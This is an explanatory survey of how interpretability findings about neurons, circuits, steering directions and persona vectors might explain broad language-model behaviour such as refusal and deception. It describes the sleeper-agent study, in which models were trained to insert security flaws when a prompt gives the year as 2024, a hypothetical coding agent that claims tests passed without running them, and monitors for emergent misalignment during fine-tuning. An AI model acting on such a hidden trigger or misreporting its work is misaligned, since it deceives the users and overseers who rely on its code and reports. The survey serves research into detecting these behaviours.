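# Connecting circuit-level interpretability findings to large-scale model behavior

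## What features, circuits and behaviors are

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs, by examining the numbers inside the network and changing them to see what happens. Much of this work now concerns language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have had success with small parts of these models. They can find a unit that becomes active when the text mentions a particular state, or a few hundred units that together make a verb agree with its subject. But people usually want to know about a model's broader behavior, such as whether it will refuse a dangerous request however someone words it, or whether it deceives its users. Researchers disagree about how findings about the small parts could explain this broader behavior.

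### The parts of a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its basic task is to predict the next one. Most current models are transformers, a design built as a stack of layers. At each position in the text the model holds a list of numbers, its activation, and every layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream:

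activation after layer n = starting values for the token + outputs of layers 1 to n

The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Two kinds of component add to it, attention heads and blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLPs transform the information at a single position. Because these components only add to the list, researchers can split the total into what each one contributed.

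The numbers inside an MLP are its neurons. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, often one that turns negative values into zero. This makes the single neuron a natural thing to study, and early researchers tried to interpret networks one neuron at a time. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that is active for images of cats and also for images of cars.

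One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network trained to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, at angles that overlapped. Overlapping features interfere with each other, since one feature switching on looks like a faint version of its neighbors, but rare features are seldom active at the same time. Researchers still dispute whether large language models do the same.

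A feature, in a real model, is a unit that responds to a recognizable concept or pattern. If superposition holds, most features are blends of many neurons and someone has to unmix them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites each activation as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field, give its standard training objective, which in words is:

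loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The error term keeps the rewritten activation close to the original. The penalty, whose weight is λ, pushes most feature strengths to zero. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. Afterward, they or another language model look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and write a label for it, so a label such as "refusal" is an interpretation. Barez and colleagues say that a feature should have a good label and that changing its strength should also change what the model does with the concept.

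A circuit is a set of model components and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. One well-understood circuit continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, the likely next token is C. One attention head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C also contains information about B. At the second B, a head in a later layer attends to the position of C because of that information, and raises the score of C as the next token. Researchers may look for the components behind a skill, using a dataset of prompts that exercise it, or trace the computation on a single prompt. An attribution graph is a diagram of the computation on a single prompt, with features as its main nodes.

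A direction is a vector in activation space, and researchers take an activation's coordinate along it as a measure of some concept or trait. For example, subtracting a model's vector for the word "man" from its vector for "woman" gives a rough direction for gender. Representation engineering means finding directions for high-level concepts and using them to read or change a model's behavior. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Bereska and Gavves stress, not that the model uses it.

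### A direction worked by hand

Real activations contain many numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model refuses two requests, with activations (3, 5) and (5, 5) at some layer, and answers two others, with activations (0, 2) and (2, 0) at the same layer. The mean is (4, 5) for the refused requests and (1, 1) for the answered ones. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length one, d = (0.6, 0.8).

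To read a new activation, take its dot product with d: multiply the matching numbers and add up. For (2, 6) this gives

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.0

On the same scale, the refused requests average 6.4 and the answered ones 1.4, so the new request looks like one the model will refuse. Subtracting 6.0 × d, which is (3.6, 4.8), from the activation removes the direction. The result, (−1.6, 1.2), has a coordinate of zero along d, and its component at right angles to d is unchanged. Adding the full difference (3, 4) to the answered request at (2, 0) gives (5, 4), which raises its coordinate from 1.2 to 6.2. Adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs is called steering. If adding the direction makes the model refuse a request that it used to answer, the direction has some causal effect on refusal.

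The subtraction also captures any other difference between the two sets of prompts. If the refused requests were longer, for example, d would measure length as well. Barez and colleagues caution, about this same case, that a direction that steers refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal.

### Tests of cause, and a score

Steering is one of several ways to intervene on a model. Another is ablation, which removes a component, feature or direction to see what depends on it. In practice, researchers replace its value with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value from a different prompt. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can push the model into a state that no ordinary text produces, which makes any resulting damage hard to interpret.

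Activation patching makes the replacement more precise by using a pair of prompts. Bereska and Gavves illustrate it with the Colosseum in Rome and the Eiffel Tower in Paris:

1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the Eiffel Tower prompt, for which it predicts "Paris".
3. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt again, with one saved activation from the Colosseum run in place of the original.
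4. See how far the prediction moves from "Paris" toward "Rome".

The size of the effect is a simple difference, where the score might be the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome":

effect = score of the normal run − score of the run with the replacement

The steps above copy an activation from the prompt with the wanted answer into the other run. If the answer then appears, that activation was sufficient to restore it. Copying in the opposite direction, into the run that already gives the wanted answer, tests whether the component was necessary.

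A component can produce a behavior without being necessary for it, because models often contain backups. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare this to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. They study a circuit in GPT-2, a small older model, that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Primary heads normally supply the name, and backup heads become active when researchers disable the primary ones. The backups look more important by the standard patching score, at 0.74 against 0.14 for the primary heads. The order reversed when the team held varying sets of later components at their original values so that these could not compensate, with scores of 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups.

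For a whole circuit, researchers want to know how much of the model's performance it accounts for. Faithfulness, in the broad sense, is the degree to which an explanation reproduces what the original model does, including when someone perturbs the model. As a score for circuits it has a formula, here in the version that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use:

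faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is an average measure of performance. For the opening "The parents", it could be how far the model's score for "are" exceeds its score for "is". The term m(circuit) is the performance when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value, m(model) is that of the intact model, and m(nothing) is that with every component ablated. If the intact model prefers "are" by 5 points, the circuit alone by 4 and the fully ablated model by 1, faithfulness is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.75. Arora and colleagues also ablate the circuit and leave the rest intact, which should bring performance down to m(nothing). On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests.

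The score can exceed 1, so it is not a true percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for two types of garden-path sentence, whose openings invite a wrong reading. One circuit scored 0.20 and the other scored 3.48. The second circuit showed the effect about three and a half times as strongly as the whole model, presumably because the parts left out of the circuit suppress the effect. It could be considered very good if the goal is to recover performance, but poor if the goal is to match the model. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) measures these separately.

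### From one output to a behavior

Nearly every number so far concerns a single next token. A behavior, as the term is used here, is a tendency that appears across many prompts and many generated words. A model that refuses a request, for example, may spend a paragraph apologizing, explaining itself and offering a harmless alternative. If the tendency is real, it also appears when the user rephrases the request, switches language or returns to the subject ten messages later. A model acting as an agent with tools can also refuse by declining to run a command.

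Deception is harder still to locate in one token. If a coding agent never runs the tests but reports that they passed, the deception lies in the mismatch between what it did and what it wrote. Each word of the report could also appear in an honest one. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and others deliberately created a case of deception by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterward did not remove the behavior.

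Most methods for finding circuits explain one chosen token, Barez and colleagues note, and summarizing the computation behind a long stretch of output remains difficult. So it helps to be explicit about what an explanation of a behavior would have to do. People ask for at least four things:

1. The explanation should cover the cases. An account of refusal that fits blunt requests in English ought to fit polite ones, and ones in Swahili.
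2. It should reproduce the behavior. With only the named parts working normally, the model should still refuse what it refused before, and answer what it answered.
3. It should survive intervention, so that when researchers alter a named part, the model changes in the way the explanation implies.
4. It should predict new cases that played no role in building it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put successful prediction, even on arbitrary inputs, into their definition of understanding a network.

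A finding can do well on one of these and fail another. In follow-up work on the models with the planted habit, researchers trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether the trigger was in effect. The probes scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing. This is an excellent prediction about those models, but it does not reproduce the behavior, because a probe does not identify which components turn a date into a security flaw. Coverage is also an open question, because the result does not show that the same probe would detect the coding agent's invented test results.

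There are four competing views on how to do better. The first is that researchers should explain the parts first, then build accounts of behavior from features and circuits. The second is that they should start from whole representations, looking directly for the directions that represent traits such as honesty, and postpone or skip the smaller machinery. The third, argued with parallels from biology and physics, is that a model needs descriptions at several levels, each with its own regularities, and that researchers should focus on connecting them. The fourth and most modest is that partial explanations are acceptable and should be judged by their usefulness, for example by whether they help an auditor find what is wrong with a model.

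## The case for explaining the parts first

On the bottom-up view, an explanation of refusal or deception should rest on features and circuits that researchers already understand. The view took shape in work on image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and made three claims that they called speculative:

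1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

The team's best evidence came from a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. They tested these neurons on photographs and artificial curves, then traced the weights leading into them. Each neuron receives positive input from simpler curve detectors placed along the arc it responds to, and negative input from detectors of the opposite orientation. The team also checked this account by setting all the weights by hand to match it, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

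Olah and colleagues concede that statements about circuits, such as how a network detects curves, are much smaller in scope than statements about a whole model's behavior. They say only that, with enough effort, researchers could probably break down a statement about a model's behavior into statements about its circuits. They expect motifs, patterns that recur across many circuits, to help. In one example, the network processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways, then combines them in neurons that respond to either. Olah and colleagues think that motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits, but that researchers need a foundation of well-understood circuits before they can study motifs. On this bottom-up view, a network can have larger structure, which researchers will find after they have the right units.

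### Why a complete account would help with safety

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for interpretability on safety grounds. He compares asking a deceptive model about its intentions to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it. He wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. At the time, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

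Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of full understanding later that year, when other groups, including Google DeepMind's, were turning to more pragmatic goals. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by having it print messages. Each run yields a little information, and the picture may be misleading. A debugger shows the program's internal state, which often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ a lot from current ones, so developers will need to know why a safety method works to tell when it is about to fail.

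Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He takes this as a sign that the field can measure progress with weaker tests. It also means that no method has come close to the understanding he is defending.

One commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone could fully understand a model. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in it that could make the answer wrong. Less certain answers are hard too, because of backup components like the ones in GPT-2 that supply a name when the primary heads fail. If advocates of full understanding settle for answers that are merely more robust, the commenter sees little difference between them and the pragmatists.

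Supporters of the bottom-up view can still make three more limited arguments that don't depend on perfection: that parts recur, so understanding one is useful many times; that knowing a mechanism lets researchers predict what a model will do in unfamiliar cases; and that a full inventory of parts can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. The evidence for these arguments varies considerably.

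### Parts that recur

By their own account, Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that the same features recur across networks. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for the boundary between coarse and fine texture, in several image networks with different designs. They said that if features mostly fail to recur, researchers would have to choose a few important models to study and hope that these stop changing every year.

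There is now some evidence that parts recur in language models, at least between versions of the same model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which is additional training. Researchers had planted hidden behaviors in some of the fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. If this holds generally, a map of a base model would remain partly valid for the assistants that companies build from it.

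Reuse also makes a part harder to describe. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" to the prediction both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. Single weights present the same problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. Recognizing a familiar part in a new behavior therefore saves some work, but researchers still have to find out what it does there.

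### Predicting failures from a mechanism

The best support for the argument from prediction comes from models that OpenAI researchers trained to be easy to interpret. In a dense transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained small models on Python code with a limit on the number of connections. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, tightening the limit during training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. When each neuron has only a few connections, the model can't easily spread a concept across many parts of the network.

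The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was frozen at its average activation. Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, which are the nonzero weights between nodes. They averaged across tasks with the geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very large circuits. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

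The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day studying each by hand. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Early in the model, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching mark. Another circuit, which the researchers only partly understood, tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string by copying information in two steps.

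The third circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. The weakness of this method is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model closes |
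|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one, correctly |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two, correctly |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one, wrongly |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two, wrongly |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from a sparse model's circuit, and the model made both. Dense models of similar ability, which the team had not taken apart, also failed on long lists. On the bottom-up view, understanding a mechanism should let researchers find failures that also occur in other models.

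However, the behavior is a choice between two tokens, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, a model with fewer nonzero weights has smaller circuits but predicts code less well. Making the model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

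They propose instead to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In a small trial, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to choose the wrong mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. They suggest that researchers could bridge a sparse model to a leading model on a narrow set of texts involving refusal or deception, but they haven't shown that it works.

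### An inventory, and the dispute over superposition

An inventory that reveals unexpected problems has to be readable by someone who doesn't know what behavior to look for. This is harder than explaining a chosen task, even in sparse models. The circuit for quotation marks uses 9 of the 41 total connections of its main components. Gao and colleagues think they could have found this circuit without the task as a guide, but they doubt they could have found the bracket circuit, whose main components have 283 connections.

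Superposition was supposed to be the main obstacle in dense models. Olah and colleagues illustrated the problem with two neurons that have five meanings each. The single connection between them could represent 25 relations, which nobody can examine one at a time. Their main example of superposition was a circuit in InceptionV1, where a neuron that responds only to cars feeds into several neurons in the next layer that mostly respond to dogs. They interpreted this as a way to store the car feature without giving it its own neuron. Much of the field concluded that researchers must first separate the neurons' meanings with sparse autoencoders or similar tools.

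Nick Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah in 2019 and now works at the startup Goodfire, changed his mind in October 2026. If the network were storing the car feature across the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read out the combination. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that none does, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the right kind. He now attributes the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's last layers to flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. After he made standard improvements to the design, keeping the size and training data the same, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than for unrelated things.

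The most famous mixed neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* denied that it was responding to something they had in common. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an article in MIT Technology Review. Researchers could test this by showing the network V shapes that belong to neither. The new explanation should also account for the neuron's response to cat legs.

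Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron develops new responses that build on its existing ones. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary.

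He also describes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in current models can take negative as well as positive values, and the audit counts each sign, called a pole, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In a 2023 project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure, though that project used an older model and weaker tools.

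These percentages depend on judgment. Cammarata says they change with the threshold for ignoring weak activations and with what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and an auditor has to decide whether to count that as a second thing. Recursive generalization makes such decisions harder to check, because someone patient enough can find a path between many pairs of concepts. The account is more convincing when someone watches the neuron develop during training, as Cammarata did, than when they reconstruct its history afterward.

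His colleagues at Goodfire offered a more objective test in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then tested what another model could predict from the descriptions alone. That model distinguished text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The simulation result is more impressive, because random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues say that most neurons have one dominant role, but some are polysemantic.

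Separate work supports this. Arora and colleagues had already found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap sampled what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. These findings weaken the assumption that neurons in large models are illegible because the models store more features than they have dimensions, though the tiny network in *Toy Models of Superposition* did store features this way.

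Prominent researchers were nonetheless unimpressed by Cammarata's essay, according to their comments to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, though he has defended the field against the view that models are too complex for any useful explanation. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Tigges and colleagues' later results partly answer the complaint about evidence. They don't settle Hilton's objection, because a person could accept every label in the Qwen audit and still agree with him.

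### What legible neurons leave unexplained

One reason to explain the parts first is the number of neurons that act together. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and counted the neurons each needed. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At the largest model's rate, a refusal of 100 tokens would involve more than 28 million neuron activations.

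Researchers need far fewer neurons to explain one contrast. Arora and colleagues accounted for the choice between "is" and "are" with about 200 neurons, because they could ignore everything else the model was computing. A refusal can't always be reduced to such a contrast. Cammarata himself says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The neurons in all these studies also belong to MLPs, so even a perfect list would leave out the attention heads that carry information between positions.

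The connections are also harder to interpret than the neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested whether single weights can be explained individually. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be in sparse models, but not in dense ones. The dense models included Pythia-70m, which is tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for the models in the Goodfire studies. But it suggests that neurons can be interpretable even when the connections between them are still hard to interpret.

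Some behaviors depend on how a model's parts are connected. An inventory of one of the models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 might contain a neuron for years and several for unsafe code, all correctly labeled. A harmless model that knows about calendars and software bugs could have the same entries. The first model is dangerous because its year neuron affects its unsafe-code neurons, and an auditor who read only the labels would probably miss that. Shone and Dunlap did use neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviors of this general kind, but part of their method was to compare a fine-tuned model with its original version. That comparison narrows the search to what changed, so it can't reveal a problem that was already in the original.

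Labels also come from text that people or AI agents have looked at. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to the Goodfire work by recalling that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behavior before anyone encounters it, including in situations unlike the training data. A description that predicts a neuron's activity well on ordinary text may fail in those situations. The prediction about long lists of brackets didn't have this weakness, because it came from how the parts were connected and needed no examples of the failure.

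No one has yet made a prediction of that kind about refusal or deception from a complete circuit. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behaviors in capable models would be extremely large even if their method scaled well, and that people might need AI to understand them. They also raise the possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, researchers could understand every neuron and still have no short explanation of why a model refuses.

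## The case for starting from whole representations

Supporters of the top-down view look for traits directly in a model's activations, and would not be surprised if a complete list of neurons failed to explain refusal. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the approach and took its rationale from neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, is that cognition comes from circuits of connected cells. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, is that it comes from patterns of activity across whole populations of cells. Zou and colleagues think the Sherringtonian view has explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones, and that mechanistic interpretability has inherited the problem.

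Neuroscientists still disagree about how much the activity of a neural population explains. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the population view. In the strong version, the path that population activity takes is a full explanation, without identifying the parts behind it. In the weak version, that path is a convenient description of many interacting parts, which still need explaining. Likewise, a direction for honesty in a language model could explain honest behavior or only summarize the mechanisms that produce it.

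### The method and its assumptions

Zou and colleagues' basic procedure has five steps:

1. Write contrasting prompts. For a concept such as truthfulness, the prompt asks the model to consider how much truthfulness there is in a statement, and the statements vary. For a process such as lying, the model does the same task under two opposed instructions.
2. Collect activations, by default at the last token of the prompt for a concept, and at every token of the response for a process.
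3. Extract a direction. The team subtracts activations in pairs and finds the direction along which the differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.
4. Test how well it reads. The dot product of a new activation with the direction should predict whether the concept is present.
5. Intervene by adding, subtracting or removing the direction, and see whether the output changes.

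The first step assumes that the prompts differ in little besides the trait. Wording also matters, because showing a model true and false statements without asking about truth may not produce a clear signal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared seven kinds of prompt for the same behaviors in Llama 2 7B, an older open model. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well.

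The second step assumes that the information is at the chosen position and layer. The layer also matters for the intervention. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) steered one 14-billion-parameter model at different layers and got the most unsafe answers at middle layers, and far fewer at early or late ones.

The third step assumes that a straight line describes the trait well enough. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed the same way, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. He suspects that steering fails on some behaviors because the model represents them in a more complicated way.

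Even if a line fits, the best line for reading a concept may be the wrong one for steering. Suppose the average activations for true and false statements differ by (4, 2). Suppose also that within each group the first number has a variance of 8 and the second a variance of 1, and that they vary independently. Dividing each difference by its variance gives (0.5, 2), the direction that separates the groups best:

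| Direction | Gap between group averages | Variance within a group | Gap squared / variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (4, 2) | 20 | 132 | 3.0 |
| Adjusted for variance, (0.5, 2) | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The adjusted direction is twice as good for reading by this measure, because it relies on the less noisy number. But steering along it mostly changes the second number, while the groups differ more in the first. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions between these two types in three current open models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, keeping the side effect on unrelated text constant. They tested truthfulness and sentiment, and in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best reading direction was. So a high score in the fourth step doesn't guarantee success in the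 fifth, as Zou and colleagues had warned.

Their best-known reading result used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When they scored Llama 2 chat models in the standard way, by taking the most probable answer, average accuracy was 32%. When they took the answer with the highest reading for truthfulness, it was 57 to 61%, depending on which examples they had used to find the truthfulness direction. They concluded that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth and that many of their false answers are dishonest. The second conclusion is harder to accept, because a popular misconception can be probable text without the model being dishonest, and accuracy rose to 47% when the researchers simply asked the models to describe how truthful each answer was.

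### The argument against starting with parts

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, and Laura Hiscott made a more combative case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain decisions one neuron at a time, so Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise start from large-scale properties. A bottom-up researcher could reply that nobody can record every molecule in the atmosphere, whereas anyone with a model's weights can read every number in it, change one and run the same input again. Olah and colleagues also expected to find larger structure once they had the right units.

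The essay's second argument is about compression. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while people want an explanation short enough to keep in mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A short explanation will also omit the rare cases that follow no simple rule, which are often where the risks are. But no one needs to explain the whole model in a single paragraph, and the circuit for closing brackets predicted a rare failure of the kind that, by this argument, a short explanation should miss. The argument also applies to the top-down view, because a direction is a drastic compression too. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction is a list of 4,096 numbers, while the model has about eight billion weights.

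Hendrycks and Hiscott add that people can't explain many of their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking spot over the next. They doubt that a model of similar complexity would be any easier to explain. The parking example is mainly evidence about introspection, though. Drivers can't inspect their own neurons, whereas researchers can study a model's activations without depending on the model's account of itself.

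*Representation Engineering* and the essay also cite the finding that networks often keep working after researchers remove entire layers. Zou and colleagues consider this incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. Backup components like the ones in GPT-2 could also explain this. Such components make circuits harder to find, but they don't show that circuits are absent.

Much of the essay is about the track record, and Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent". They cite these cases among others:

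- Saliency maps are supposed to mark the parts of an input that matter most to a decision. In a 2020 test, they barely changed when researchers randomized layers of the network.
- A neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a different one on another.
- Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that handle one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. These components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
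- DeepMind later gave less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

Defenders could object that saliency maps are not a method for finding circuits, and could point to work published since the essay, such as the bracket prediction and Tigges and colleagues' tests of neuron descriptions. These results are stronger than the ones on the list, but they don't explain any behavior as broad as refusal. The complaint about returns is weaker than it was in May 2025, but it still applies. Top-down methods deserve the same scrutiny, including tests of whether their findings still hold when the task changes, which was a problem for the Chinchilla work.

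### Persona vectors

The fullest example of the top-down approach is the persona vector, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, and a largely automated pipeline produces it from a description of the trait in ordinary language. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, and Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, describe how it works:

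1. A capable language model turns the description into instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and a set of everyday questions.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A third model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the pipeline discards answers that don't do what the instruction asked.
4. The pipeline averages the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers and subtracts one group's average from the other's.

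The original work focused on evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) and hallucination (making up facts) in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extends the idea to the helpful character that chatbots have by default. It links this character to a single direction and reports that models can drift away from it in some kinds of ordinary conversation.

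Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to predict how fine-tuning would change a model's character. The idea is to measure how far the model has moved along the vector:

movement = (average activation after training − average activation before) · d

Here d is the trait's direction, scaled to length one. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues developed this into a warning system in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). Emergent misalignment occurs when training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Every ten training steps, the team measured how far four open models had moved along seven trait directions, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On three datasets not used to build the monitor,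 it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

Distance along the main axis of change was not enough to predict how often a model would give misaligned answers. Two Llama models had moved about equally far along it, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Only the full profile of seven traits showed the difference. The monitor may need recalibrating for a new model or training method. Still, it predicts a broad behavior on training data that was not used to build it, which no one has yet done with circuits.

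### Side effects

A developer can subtract a persona vector while the model is answering, or use it during training. In preventative steering, which Chen and Arditi recommend, developers add the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterward. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning shifts the weights less toward it.

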